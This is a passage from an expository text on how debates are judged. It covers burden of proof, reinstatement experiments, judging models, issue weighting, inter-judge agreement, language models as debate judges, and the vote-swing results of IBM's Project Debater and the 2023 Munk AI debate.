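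E is weak as Ben states it, but it raises a serious question about what else the money could do. The fairest verdict is that Ana's failure to answer E leaves a gap in her case but doesn't show that primary schools are a better use of the money. A judge who follows the competitive convention will accept the claim because she didn't answer it, although Ana and Ben never agreed to that convention.

### The last word and the burden of proof

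Ben's silence about F is different because he had no chance to reply, so calling F a dropped argument would be unfair. Yet any rule that lets unanswered moves stand favours whoever speaks last.

Suppose a judge takes Ana's claim as the first move, reads an implied "why?" after it, and treats A and F as two separate answers. Ana needs only one good answer. F is in because nobody replied to it, so she finishes ahead even if E defeats A. E can't count as a reply to F because Ben made E before Ana made F, and in Prakken's system a move can reply only to an earlier move.

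But if the money would do more good in primary schools, that counts against F as much as against A. Prakken recognises that an argument from early in a dialogue may also defeat a later one, and that if nobody repeats it, the current winner may not be the player whom the arguments support. To prove that his rule agrees with the underlying logic, he has to assume that the players have made every such argument explicitly.

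A judge can complete the exchange herself by asking whether anything Ben had already said applies to F. She uses only his own words, so she isn't inventing a new objection for him. Many competitive formats reduce the problem by forbidding new arguments in the final speeches. Under that rule, Ana could have used her last turn to answer D and E but not to introduce parents' work.

If arguments E and F attack each other and neither is stronger, both remain undecided. The burden of proof can then break the tie. If Ana has to show that the city should subsidise preschool, an undecided claim isn't enough, and Ben wins. If the city already pays for preschool and Ben wants it to stop, a judge might give him the burden instead, and Ana would win with the same arguments.

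A judge could also place a burden on each statement separately. In Visser's game, every commitment brings a potential burden of proof. Ben gave no support for E, so Ana might say it should be dropped, but she gave no support for F either. If the judge strikes out both, D stands unanswered and Ben wins. If debaters have to support a statement only when asked, both statements remain, because neither debater asked. The judge then faces the tie again and has to decide who carries the burden for the debate as a whole.

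It should therefore be clear before the debate starts which side has the burden of proof. Even then, a judge has to decide what counts as a tie. She may think F is slightly stronger than E, and whether that is enough depends on how much proof she requires.

### How far confidence recovers

Under formal rules of this kind, an argument regains its full standing once something defeats its attackers. Logicians call this reinstatement. People seem to regain only part of their confidence in the argument.

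In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. Each person read six sets of three short arguments. In one set, the first argument is that Alex's car battery isn't working, so the car will halt. The attack is that the battery is working, because it was changed today. The defence is that nobody changed the battery today, because the garage was closed. Participants rated the first argument's conclusion on a scale from 1, certainly false, to 7, certainly true.

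Average confidence was 5.9 when people saw only the first argument. It fell to 4.0 after the attack and rose to 5.2 after the defence. The defence recovered 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost, or nearly two thirds. The remaining gap was statistically significant.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment hold back their own doubts until the experimenter raises an objection, and then start to think of others that the defence doesn't answer. They therefore advise that software that argues with people should avoid topics that may bring up an objection, even one with a good answer. This conflicts with Johnson's view that arguers have a duty to bring up standard objections. An arguer who follows Johnson may persuade people less but give them a better basis for deciding. Avoiding an objection matters less in a debate, where the opponent will probably raise it anyway.

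Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Rahwan and colleagues asked 18 other people how far the third argument weakened the second. Confidence in the attacker's conclusion fell from 5.1 to 4.1, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so on average these people were unsure about the attack rather than rejecting it. Formal reinstatement applies only when the attack is out. If the attack still has some force, people are right not to return to their original confidence.

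In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study online with eight sets of arguments, six of them from the original. Of the 130 people they recruited, 103 completed it. Average confidence in the first argument was 5.61 when it was presented alone and 5.21 after the attack and defence. Confidence again did not fully recover, but the gap of 0.4 points was smaller than the 0.7 in Dubai.

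They also tested the idea that an objection releases doubts people had been holding back. If the surprise of a new objection causes the gap, showing all three arguments at once should reduce it. A second group of 130 people saw the arguments this way, and the 96 who finished gave an average rating of 5.12, no higher than the first group's. A third group first read general versions of the arguments, such as the rule that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Their ratings were higher before the attack and after the defence, but a similar gap remained. These results count against the idea that objections release held-back doubts, although the second group may have given more neutral ratings because its task was harder.

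Participants may also have interpreted the attacks as mutual when the researchers intended them to be one-way, as many of Cramer and Guillaume's participants did with similar pairs of arguments. In that case, the defence doesn't clearly defeat the attack, so lower confidence would be reasonable. The order of the arguments might also have had an effect, since the original argument always came first.

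Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that judges *should* leave one. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody changes probability theory to fit their mistakes. If Ana had fully answered Ben's objection about the families, a judge would have no reason to rate move A lower just because he raised it. If the judge still feels less sure, she should work out why. The reason might be a weakness in the reply or an objection that Ben never made.

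Sometimes two answers to the same attack contradict each other. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, give an example in which Alice said she would be at the library, but John says that she fell ill. One person replies that John is a liar who makes up stories about Alice, his mother. Another says the same but calls Alice his daughter. Alice can't be both, so the replies attack each other, but each gives a reason to ignore John. Logicians call this floating reinstatement.

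The grounded labelling leaves everything in the example undecided. A rule called preferred semantics considers each reply in turn and accepts whatever survives both times, so it accepts that Alice is at the library. In a second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared floating with ordinary reinstatement. Confidence recovered in both groups, with no significant difference between them, which fits preferred semantics better than the grounded labelling. With so few people, however, they could have missed a modest difference.

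Guillaume and colleagues asked 130 young adults to draw the attacks between arguments and judge which arguments were acceptable. They thought the earlier seven-point scale was hard to compare with theories that have only three verdicts, which are accepted, rejected and undecided. They also added a pattern with three replies to the attack, in which the first attacks the second, the second the third, and the third the first. The table shows what three rules predict for the original argument, including a less familiar rule called CF2, which accepts one of the three replies at a time.

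| Replies to the attack | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Two replies that attack each other | undecided | accepted | accepted |
| Three replies that attack each other in a circle | undecided | undecided | accepted |

The attacks that participants drew generally matched the theory. Some less well-known rules were better than the best-known ones at predicting which arguments people accepted. A judge who uses the grounded labelling may therefore be more cautious than most of the audience.

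That caution is sometimes justified. If two witnesses say that a document is a forgery but name different forgers, at least one of them is wrong. A listener may still conclude that the document is a forgery, but a careful judge may wonder whether to trust either witness. Rahwan and colleagues quote the philosopher John Horty, who found, without doing a formal survey, that most people he showed a similar example were suspicious of the shared conclusion.

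## Weighing the points and agreeing on a verdict

At the end of the preschool exchange, Ben hasn't answered Ana's point about working parents, and Ana hasn't answered Ben's claim about primary schools. A judge can mark both points as in, or both as undecided, without knowing how much weight either deserves. Debating contests need a way to decide such debates, because a tournament can't produce finalists unless every debate has a result.

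### What contest judges look for

In *Winning Debates*, a guide to debating at the world university championships, the coach Steven Johnson describes three ways to judge a debate. A judge can ask whether the motion (the statement under debate) is true, which debaters showed more skill, or who did more to move her towards their side.

The same judge can reach different verdicts under these models. Suppose she is 70 percent sure before the preschool debate that the city should pay, and 60 percent sure afterwards. Ana wins if the judge votes on truth, because she still thinks the claim is probably right, but Ben wins if she votes on movement, because he has shifted her by ten points. Her confidence levels don't show who argued more skillfully, since Ben may have argued brilliantly or Ana may have been careless.

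Each model has a weakness. A judge who votes on truth may give the verdict she would have given before anyone spoke. A judge who votes on skill may reward an impressive speech that has little to do with the motion. When a judge votes on movement, how far each side can move her depends on where she started. If she was already 95 percent sure that the city should pay, Ana could move her toward that view by five points at most, while Ben could move her away from it by 95.

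A judge first identifies the issues, which are the questions that the two sides dispute and that bear on the motion, such as whether preschool improves school results. She then decides who won each issue and how much each one matters, and reports her decision. When she gives her reasons, the losing side can see which issue decided the debate.

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) publishes a manual for its judges, who rank the four teams in each debate, two on each side of the motion, from first to fourth. According to WUDC, organisers overhauled the manual in 2021, and the team in charge of the 2026 championship in Sofia made the latest changes. According to an older edition, apparently from before the overhaul, teams win "by being persuasive with respect to the burdens their side" is trying to prove, within the rules of the format. A speaker therefore gains nothing by being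 persuasive about something irrelevant.

Judges have to imagine being an "ordinary intelligent voter". This voter has no view on the motion, reads newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge, and sees through fallacies. According to the older manual, few real people, if any, are like this. The imagined voter is still useful because verdicts would otherwise depend on who happened to be judging.

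Of Johnson's three models, this seems closest to movement. The imaginary voter starts undecided, so both sides have the same distance to move her. But the manual forbids judges to credit a speech they consider irrational on the grounds that she would have fallen for it. A speech therefore has to persuade somebody who reasons well, which brings back part of the skill model.

The manual also limits what can persuade this voter. Style without reasons earns nothing, and neither does the number or cleverness of the arguments alone. Judges weigh an argument by how central it was to the debate and how well the speakers showed that it mattered, not by their own view of its importance. They may use only knowledge that a well-read person would have. A judge who knew the details of the city's education budget would have to ignore them when judging Ana and Ben, but she could still assume that the city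 can't spend the same money twice. Two judges might disagree about whether the voter has heard that gains from preschool often fade, so some variation between judges remains.

A different ideal of judging developed in American debate contests. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, describes how college debates began in the nineteenth century as public events with student audiences. In the 1920s a single expert judge replaced the audience, mainly so that tournaments could fit in many rounds. Judges later stopped rewarding delivery. By the 1970s, participants saw judges less as representatives of the public and more as "objective" though fallible calculators of where each issue stood. Debaters call a judge who brings no views of her own *tabula rasa*, or a blank slate.

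Jacobs defends this tradition as a way of testing claims. Debaters want to win, but a judge who applies standards of argument can use that motive to find out what is true. Jacobs lists six obligations for debaters, including engaging with the other side's arguments, answering attacks on their own, and meeting the burden of proof. By that list, Ana failed to answer when she stayed silent about primary schools, whatever a listener thinks of her speaking.

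A judge acting as an ordinary intelligent voter would decide some debates differently from one acting as a blank slate. American debaters came to speak so fast that Jacobs thinks an outsider would find a modern round unwatchable. A judge who tallies issues can still credit every argument she manages to write down. The older WUDC manual counts speaking too fast to be understood as a failure to persuade, because judges can't be persuaded by reasons they can't follow.

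Judges can still disagree when they set aside their own opinions. Five judges decided the final of the 2012 National Debate Tournament, the main American college championship, by three votes to two. Galloway (2012), one of the majority, called it one of the closest finals he had judged in *Judges Ballots 2012*. He voted for Georgetown because he thought describing the world as complex was better than describing it as linear, and less likely to lead to war. His explanation doesn't make clear whether Georgetown had established this or he believed it himself.

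### When dominating the conversation counts as winning

Contest rules give each speaker a fixed time and penalize anyone who exceeds it. Broadcast election debates often let politicians compete for the floor, so winning or losing may depend partly on who gets to speak. *Criteria For Winning And Losing A Political Debate* (1998), a conference paper about radio election debates, uses four criteria to name a winner. The author is almost certainly Sandvik, since the paper cites Sandvik's earlier work as the source of its own claims.

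| Criterion | How the analyst applies it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fallacious moves | check each move against the rules for a critical discussion | sound argument |
| Amount of speech | count each politician's words | holding the floor |
| Successful interruptions | count attempts that make the other speaker stop | taking the floor |
| Control of topic | see who gets favourable topics discussed | steering the conversation |

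The first criterion identifies an argumentative winner. The other three identify an interactional winner, and all of them reward dominance in some form. Sandvik treats the politician who says the most as dominant, while admitting that some people can dominate with a few well-placed remarks. Control of topic is closely tied to status and power. Sandvik is less consistent about interruptions, associating them with competition and dominance in the main text but denying in a note that successful interruptions are linked to dominance in this kind of debate. Even if the note is right, the criterion rewards a speaker for stopping someone else from finishing.

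Sandvik doesn't admire this behaviour. The paper opens with Sandvik's worry that public debate is turning into a game, and that the qualities that win a game need not be good ones. The criteria describe what a politician has to do well in a format that encourages quarrelling. But Sandvik accepts that using them to pick a winner turns a description into a standard. A jury that adopted them would encourage the next pair of politicians to interrupt more.

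The studio jury in the Dutch debate held Bos's constant interrupting against him, but any interruptions that succeeded would have counted in his favour under Sandvik's third criterion. The jury and someone applying that criterion could agree about how often he interrupted and still draw opposite conclusions.

Scoring control of topic also changes how a judge treats an ignored argument. Under the competitive convention on dropped arguments, Ana loses ground for ignoring Ben's claim about primary schools. But Sandvik observes that a speaker can show power by ignoring a topic completely. Ana refused to discuss primary schools and the debate ended on a topic that suited her, so a judge who scored control of topic could reasonably give her that exchange.

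### Counting issues and weighing them

Suppose a judge divides the preschool debate into three issues. She gives Ana the issue of school results, because the lottery study resolved Ben's objection and a temporary gain still counts. She also gives Ana the issue of parents' work, which Ben didn't dispute. She gives Ben the issue of how the money is used, because Ana never replied to his point. If she counts issues, Ana wins two to one.

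Now suppose she thinks that the best use of the money matters more than the other two issues together.

| Issue | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| School results | Ana | 0.25 |
| Parents' work | Ana | 0.20 |
| Use of the money | Ben | 0.55 |

The weights of Ana's two issues add up to 0.45, so Ben wins by 0.55 to 0.45, even though the judge hasn't changed her mind about who won any issue. With the same winner on each issue, Ben wins the debate whenever the use of the money has a weight above one half.

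The result of counting also depends on how finely the judge divides the debate. She could split school results into two issues, whether preschool causes the gain and whether the gain lasts. Ana would win the first and Ben the second, tying the count at two. Splitting parents' work into mothers' work and fathers' work would then put Ana ahead again. Weights are harder to manipulate this way, because the judge can divide the 0.20 weight for parents' work between the two halves, and Ana gains nothing.

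The table also treats every issue as won outright, although Ana may have won hers clearly and Ben may have only just won his. Suppose the judge gives Ana 80 percent of each of her two issues and Ben 60 percent of his. Ana's score is then

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.58

and Ben's is 0.42. Ana wins again, although the weights are the same as before. This scoring seems fairer to the debaters, since Ben gave no reason for his claim and a judge may not want to treat it as fully established. It also requires three more numbers that the judge has to estimate.

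No formula can supply the weights. The older WUDC manual tells judges to take them from the debate, by asking how well the speakers argued that an issue was important. Ben didn't argue that the whole question was where the money would do the most good, and Ana didn't say why a city should help parents now. So a judge who gives the use of the money a weight of 0.55 is relying on her own sense of what matters in public spending. Many people would share it, because a policy can be good and still be a poor use of money. But Ben would have a much stronger claim to that weight if he had argued for it.

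The weight also determines how much dropping an argument hurts a debater. The American league NCFCA tells judges in its *Debate Judge Prep Information* that a debater need not lose for ignoring an argument that a more important one outweighs. Ana could rely on that advice if the use of the money had a weight of 0.1, but its weight was 0.55, so it was the one issue she had to answer.

### How often judges agree

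If judges choose different weights, they should sometimes name different winners. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often two judges agree, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of debates on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge votes for each side. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

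Suppose two judges watch the same 100 debates and agree on the winner in 70. Each votes for the proposition in half the debates and the opposition in the other half. By chance, both would choose the proposition in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the debates and the opposition in another 0.25, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means the judges' agreement is 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

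The same 70 percent agreement can mean much less. If both judges vote for the opposition in 80 debates out of 100, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa falls to 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. Most of their agreement now comes from a shared habit of voting for the opposition.

In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* (2014), Eric Barnes measured agreement among some of the world's best contest judges at a tournament of 16 leading teams. Each of the 20 preliminary debates had four teams and a panel of three experienced judges. Barnes also recruited 40 staff, faculty and students who had never taken part in competitive speaking. They received about half an hour of instruction and then judged the same debates in separate panels. Every judge ranked the four teams in writing before any discussion.

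Four teams make six pairs. To compare two judges, Barnes counted the pairs of teams they had ranked in opposite orders. He then added the three counts for each panel, which gives a score between 0 and 12.

| Disagreement before discussion | Experienced panels | Lay panels |
|---|---|---|
| None or minor (0 to 4) | 47% | 28% |
| Moderate (6) | 24% | 32% |
| Significant (8) | 12% | 12% |
| Extreme (10 or 12) | 18% | 28% |
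| Average score | 5.9 | 6.5 |

No experienced panel began in full agreement, and about 30 percent began with significant or extreme disagreement. Random rankings gave an average of 8.9. Barnes had expected experience to make a larger difference, and the gap between the two averages was not statistically significant. Because he had to discard some incomplete forms, the percentages probably come from 17 experienced panels, so "18 percent" would be three panels.

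Barnes gives no kappa, but it can be estimated roughly from his averages. Each panel has three pairs of judges and six pairs of teams, which makes 18 comparisons. Experienced judges disagreed on an average of 5.9 of these, so two of them put a pair of teams in the same order about 67 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so kappa is about 0.34 for the experienced judges. For the lay judges it is about 0.28. These figures cover the whole ranking, and judges might agree more or less often about who came first.

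The true values may be slightly lower, because the judges shared a preference for certain positions. Teams in the closing opposition, which speaks last, tended to do better with both kinds of judge, and teams in the opening government, which speaks first, did worse. The pattern was stronger among the lay judges. Barnes found the same pattern in seven years of results from this tournament and at the 2014 world championship. He concludes that the pattern comes from how these positions relate to an audience, since people with no experience of contests show it too.

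This looks like an advantage for whoever speaks last, but the judges aren't necessarily making a mistake. The last team has heard everyone else and can pick the issues that matter most, so it may actually argue better. Either way, a team's result depends partly on the position it drew.

WUDC judges discuss their disagreements until the panel has a single ranking, whereas each judge at the World Schools championship decides independently and has one vote, according to WSDC's (2021) training slides. On average, Barnes's experienced judges changed the order of 1.8 pairs of teams between their first opinion and the panel's decision, and lay judges changed 1.3. He can't tell whether the experienced judges learned more from each other or abandoned good first impressions.

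Panels may agree with each other more than individuals do. In five debates Barnes had enough volunteers for two lay panels, which deliberated separately. They produced identical rankings twice and differed by an average of 0.8 pairs. Five debates are too few to establish much, and no debate had two experienced panels. Lay and experienced panels differed by at most one pair in 44 percent of cases, but small differences added up over the tournament. If the lay panels had chosen the four finalists, two of the actual finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

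With a kappa of 0.34, one judge's verdict is weak evidence of how another judge would have ranked the same teams. Even a high kappa would not have shown that the judges were right, because judges can agree when they share a prejudice. Measuring their accuracy requires questions with known answers, as in some experiments on AI debate. Barnes advises judges to be humble about their first impressions, which seems right.

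### Predicting the winner from the arguments

Computer scientists have tried to predict who won a debate from the arguments themselves. If the winner were determined by which arguments attack which, a program could compute the verdict without judges. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tried this in 2023 with debates from a Catalan university tournament. They used people's annotations of the speeches to build networks of arguments, and based their predictions on rules for deciding which arguments survive the attacks on them.

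Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Debatrix*, point out how little data this involved. The collection has 29 debates, all on the same motion, and Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues kept only six of them for testing. Each test debate therefore changes the accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and random guessing would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. Even a high score would be weak evidence that the method worked, and the method might not work for debates on other subjects.

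A more basic limit is that the program relies on human annotation. Before it can calculate anything, people have to mark what the speakers argued and how their arguments relate, just as a judge does when drawing arrows between Ana's and Ben's moves. The calculation adds consistency, but it can't correct an annotator who treated a separate proposal as an attack.

*Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) covers online debates in which two people take turns and an audience or a panel votes. It numbers the turns and groups them into rounds, which preserves their order. A plain network of attacks doesn't record the order of turns, which might affect how people vote. But a program trained on such votes would learn to predict them, including any given to a debater just for speaking last.

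Networks can also give each argument a degree of strength instead of a label. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses a method called Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD), in which every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. An attacker with a strength of 0.5 takes away half of its target's initial strength, leaving 0.25. A supporter with the same strength raises its target to 0.75.

The attack rule can be applied by hand to the preschool exchange. Assume that B attacks A, C attacks B, D attacks C and F attacks D, that E attacks nothing, and that there are no support links. Nothing attacks F, so it keeps 0.5. The other strengths follow in turn:

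- D: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- C: 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375
- B: 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) ≈ 0.31
- A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.34

With the same arrows, the grounded labelling labels A, C, E and F "in" and B and D "out". Every argument that is in has a higher strength than every argument that is out, but A's strength doesn't return to 0.5 even though Ana has answered the attack on it. People's confidence in the reinstatement experiments also recovered only partly.

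E and F, the two claims for which nobody gave any evidence, come out strongest, at 0.5 each. They keep their full strength because no one attacked them, and every argument starts with the same value, however good it is. A judge could start E lower because Ben gave no reason for it, but she would then be weighing the arguments herself before the calculation began.

### Language models as judges of human debates

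A language model can read a transcript and name a winner without anyone drawing a network first. It still needs criteria for winning, which usually come from the person who writes its instructions. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), the judge's instructions mention clarity, factual accuracy and use of evidence, rebuttals, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence. Most contest judges would recognise this list. But if one side is more consistent and the other more persuasive, the model has to weigh the two, and readers may have no way to find out what weights it used.

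The same paper argues that a judge's weaknesses don't make a contest unfair, because the game is symmetric and both debaters face the same judge. That is a reasonable claim about fairness, but it doesn't show that the verdict is good, since a judge who always chose the more concise speaker would also treat both sides alike.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, compared how 23 language models and human raters judged 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The speeches averaged about 614 words. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech to support the topic, and the models answered the same question.

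To see whether a model could stand in for a person, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of human raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches. They calculated a weighted kappa for each pair, then replaced one rater with the model and calculated it again. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and one, Qwen-72B, agreed with them more. Because raters had few speeches in common, the researchers also compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking based on average human ratings. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, although some advanced ones, such as OpenAI's o3, did poorly.

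The stronger models scored more harshly than people did. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below what the human raters gave them. A model can therefore rank speeches in nearly the same order as people do but score some of them much lower. The order matters more for choosing a winner, but a contest that also awards speaker points would get very different scores from a model than from people.

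The harshness also complicates the use of kappa. The smaller of two Llama models had a higher kappa with human raters than the larger one, but it ranked the speeches less like they did. Sternlicht and colleagues think this may be because kappa depends on how often each judge uses each score. A model whose scores are spread like people's can do well on kappa even if it often gives the high scores to the wrong speeches. Anyone replacing a human judge with a model should check both kappa and how closely the rankings match.

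Five of the best-performing models also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. Models from other companies gave GPT-4.1 higher ratings too, which suggests the result isn't only a model favouring writing like its own. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for about 600 words. But no human rated these new speeches. The models' agreement with people on the older speeches doesn't guarantee that people would also prefer GPT-4.1's, and newer models may judge differently.

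These results concern opening speeches, which contain no replies. A model could rate them exactly as people do and still be unable to tell whether Ana had answered Ben. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* comes closer to testing that skill. It asks models to rank the arguments in a debate and compares their rankings with QuAD's. Longer debates seem to make this harder for the models. The comparison also treats QuAD's ranking as correct, so a model would score lower for ranking Ben's bare claim E below Ana's lottery study, although many human judges would rank them that way too.

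Researchers have found that language models used as judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in their instructions, or because it is longer. Sternlicht and colleagues mention both problems in their review of earlier work, along with too much attention to style and grammar. With two separate answers, a tester can check for the effect of order by swapping them and seeing whether the verdict changes. A debate can't be reversed so easily, because Ben's first objection makes no sense until Ana has mentioned a study. The tester can swap the debaters' names, or ask "Ben or Ana?" instead of "Ana or Ben?", but the same person still speaks last.

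Human contests deal with part of this problem by having teams change sides. Jacobs describes how American teams alternate between the affirmative and the negative from one debate to the next. A language model could likewise judge Ana and Ben twice, with Ben defending the subsidy the second time. If the model chose the affirmative both times, it might favor the affirmative side in general or this subsidy in particular, and finding out which would take debates on other motions.

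## Letting the audience vote

An audience can name a winner without anyone drawing arrows between arguments or giving weights to issues. Each listener votes by whatever standard she likes. When the organiser polls the audience on the motion before and after the debate, the winner is usually the side with the better vote swing, which is the change in its share of the vote. The first vote is needed because if most of the audience already agreed with Ana before she spoke, a majority for her at the end would not show that she had persuaded anyone.

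### A machine debates preschool

On 11 February 2019, an IBM system called Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan in San Francisco on whether to subsidise preschool. Natarajan had won the European universities championship in 2012 and reached the world final in 2016. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the machine worked. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, sorted them by which side they supported, and arranged them into speeches that it read aloud. To prepare its rebuttals, it listed claims the other side might make. It then converted Natarajan's speech to text, searched the text for those claims, and replied to the ones it found.

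Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare. They took turns speaking, with the machine going first, and each gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute closing statement. According to VentureBeat (2019), the machine argued that preschool helps the poor, prepares children for success and reduces crime, and that helping the less fortunate is a moral obligation. Natarajan replied that the money could do more for the most disadvantaged if it were spent elsewhere, and that preschool subsidies are mainly a political handout to the middle class.

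Natarajan's first point resembles Ben's move E, but he supplied the link that Ben left out. He called it unrealistic to expect a government to have an unlimited budget for helpful programmes (Fox 13, 2019), so a judge can see the attack more easily than in Ben's version. The Fox 13 reporter thought that the machine's rebuttal sounded more like a continuation of its opening speech than a reply, and that the machine saved its best counter-arguments for the end.

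A judge who scored replies might have used those observations to choose a winner, but the official result depended only on the audience's votes. *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes the audience as hundreds of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference.

### Three scores from one vote

Before the debate, 79 percent of the audience favoured subsidies and 13 percent opposed them, leaving 8 percent undecided. WRAL TechWire's *How long will it be before an Artificial Intelligence can beat a* reports that support dropped to 62 percent afterwards. VentureBeat gives a change of 17 percent on each side, which suggests that opposition rose to about 30 percent.

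| Way of scoring | Project Debater | Natarajan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote afterwards | 62% | about 30% | Project Debater |
| Vote swing | −17 points | about +17 points | Natarajan |
| Gain as a share of the voters available | no gain | 17 of 87, about 20% | Natarajan |

The organisers judged the debate by the vote swing, so Natarajan won. VentureBeat called it a draw at changing minds, saying that 17 percent of each camp had switched, but that can't be right. If 17 percent of supporters and 17 percent of opponents had changed sides, support would have fallen only to about 68 percent, and Natarajan would still have gained about 11 points because he had far more people to win over. VentureBeat probably counted the same swing twice, once as a loss for the machine and once as a gain for Natarajan.

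The last row of the table addresses a complaint by Slonim and colleagues about swings. Project Debater could gain at most 21 points, from the 13 percent against its side and the 8 percent undecided, while Natarajan could gain 87. One way to correct for this is to divide each side's gain by the number of voters it could have won. The correction doesn't change the winner here, because Project Debater lost support. It can never change the winner if the undecided share stays the same, since one side's gain is then the other's loss.

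Measuring each side's gain as a share of the points available to it can change the winner when both sides gain from the undecided. If the final vote had been 82 percent for the machine and 18 percent for Natarajan, with nobody left undecided, Natarajan would have won on swing, by 5 points to 3. But the machine would have gained 3 of its 21 available points, or 14 percent, and Natarajan only 5 of his 87, or 6 percent.

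An uneven first vote also gives the smaller side an advantage that has nothing to do with argument. If one person in ten on each side switched through boredom or carelessness, the machine would lose 7.9 points and gain 1.3, giving Natarajan a swing of 6.6 points regardless of what he said. More than a quarter of each side would have had to switch at random to produce all 17 points, so Natarajan very likely did persuade people. But a swing of two or three points from a starting vote like this one would be weak evidence of persuasion.

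It isn't even clear how big this win was. Carville and Kahn wrote that the machine "came close", and Fortune (2019) later described a narrow defeat. Yet by the end, the side favouring subsidies had a net loss of more than a fifth of its original supporters. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that IBM conceded the loss.

The audience also said which debater had better enriched their knowledge of the subject. More than half chose Project Debater and about 20 percent chose Natarajan, yet the audience moved towards Natarajan's position. These results are compatible, because a listener who already supports subsidies can learn a lot from more studies in their favour, but her vote can't move any further in that direction. One good point about priorities may be enough to change her vote. In Krabbe's terms, Natarajan won in the victory sense, while Project Debater did more to supply a benefit, though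 to the listeners rather than to either debater.

### Why Project Debater's builders did not rely on votes

Slonim and colleagues write that "there is no single agreed-upon metric" for deciding who won a debate. Besides uneven starting votes, they point out that personal opinions influence votes and that it is hard to assemble a large, impartial audience, let alone do it often enough to track a system's progress.

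The researchers asked online raters to judge written speeches instead. For each of 78 motions, 20 people read a supporting speech by the machine, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by the machine. The raters then scored how far they agreed that the first speaker was giving a decent performance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was above the neutral 3 for all but three motions, and at least 4 for 50 of them. This test is repeatable and doesn't depend on whether the raters change their minds about the motion. But both speakers can give a decent performance, so the scores don't show who won. The expert had also recorded the opposing speech in answer to another person, not to the machine.

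Slonim and colleagues also explained why debate had been harder for AI than chess or Go. Games have a clear winner, so a system can learn from the results of its own play. Their moves are well defined, and a program can often put a value on each one. There are also huge numbers of complete game records to learn from. A system can win a game with tactics that people can't interpret, but the researchers thought it implausible that anyone could win a debate with a strategy that humans can't follow, especially if a human audience picks the winner. They concluded that debating lay in a territory "where humans still prevail".

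The argument about winners doesn't quite fit the 2019 event, which had a rule for winning as exact as the one in chess. But the rule didn't connect the win to what the speakers said. A system could learn from vote swings, but it would learn to produce them by any means that worked on that audience.

### The Munk Debate on AI

A debate about AI shows how fragile a swing can be. On 22 June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's results page, reports a 3 percent swing against the motion and a win for the opponents.

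Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports a first vote of 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against. The second vote was initially announced as 61 to 39, but a reader's comment quotes a later official tally of 64 to 36. Global Nerdy puts the opponents' gain at 4 percent, and the reader suspects that rounding explains the difference. On any of these figures, Bengio and Tegmark kept a clear majority but lost the debate.

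The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many people answered. Differences in who replied could have produced the result on their own. Suppose 1,000 people voted before the debate, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 70 percent of those in favour and 80 percent of those against answered the email, the second vote would be 469 to 264, and support for the motion would fall from 67 percent to 64. People who thought their side had done well might easily be keener to reply. The official result is clear under the rule, but it is poor evidence that LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone.

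Munk Debates (2023) also stated in a summary that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a 3-point swing can't show this. The swing would have been the same if 20 percent of the audience had moved against the motion and 17 percent towards it. Before the debate, 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds, and the vote totals from before and after don't show how many did.

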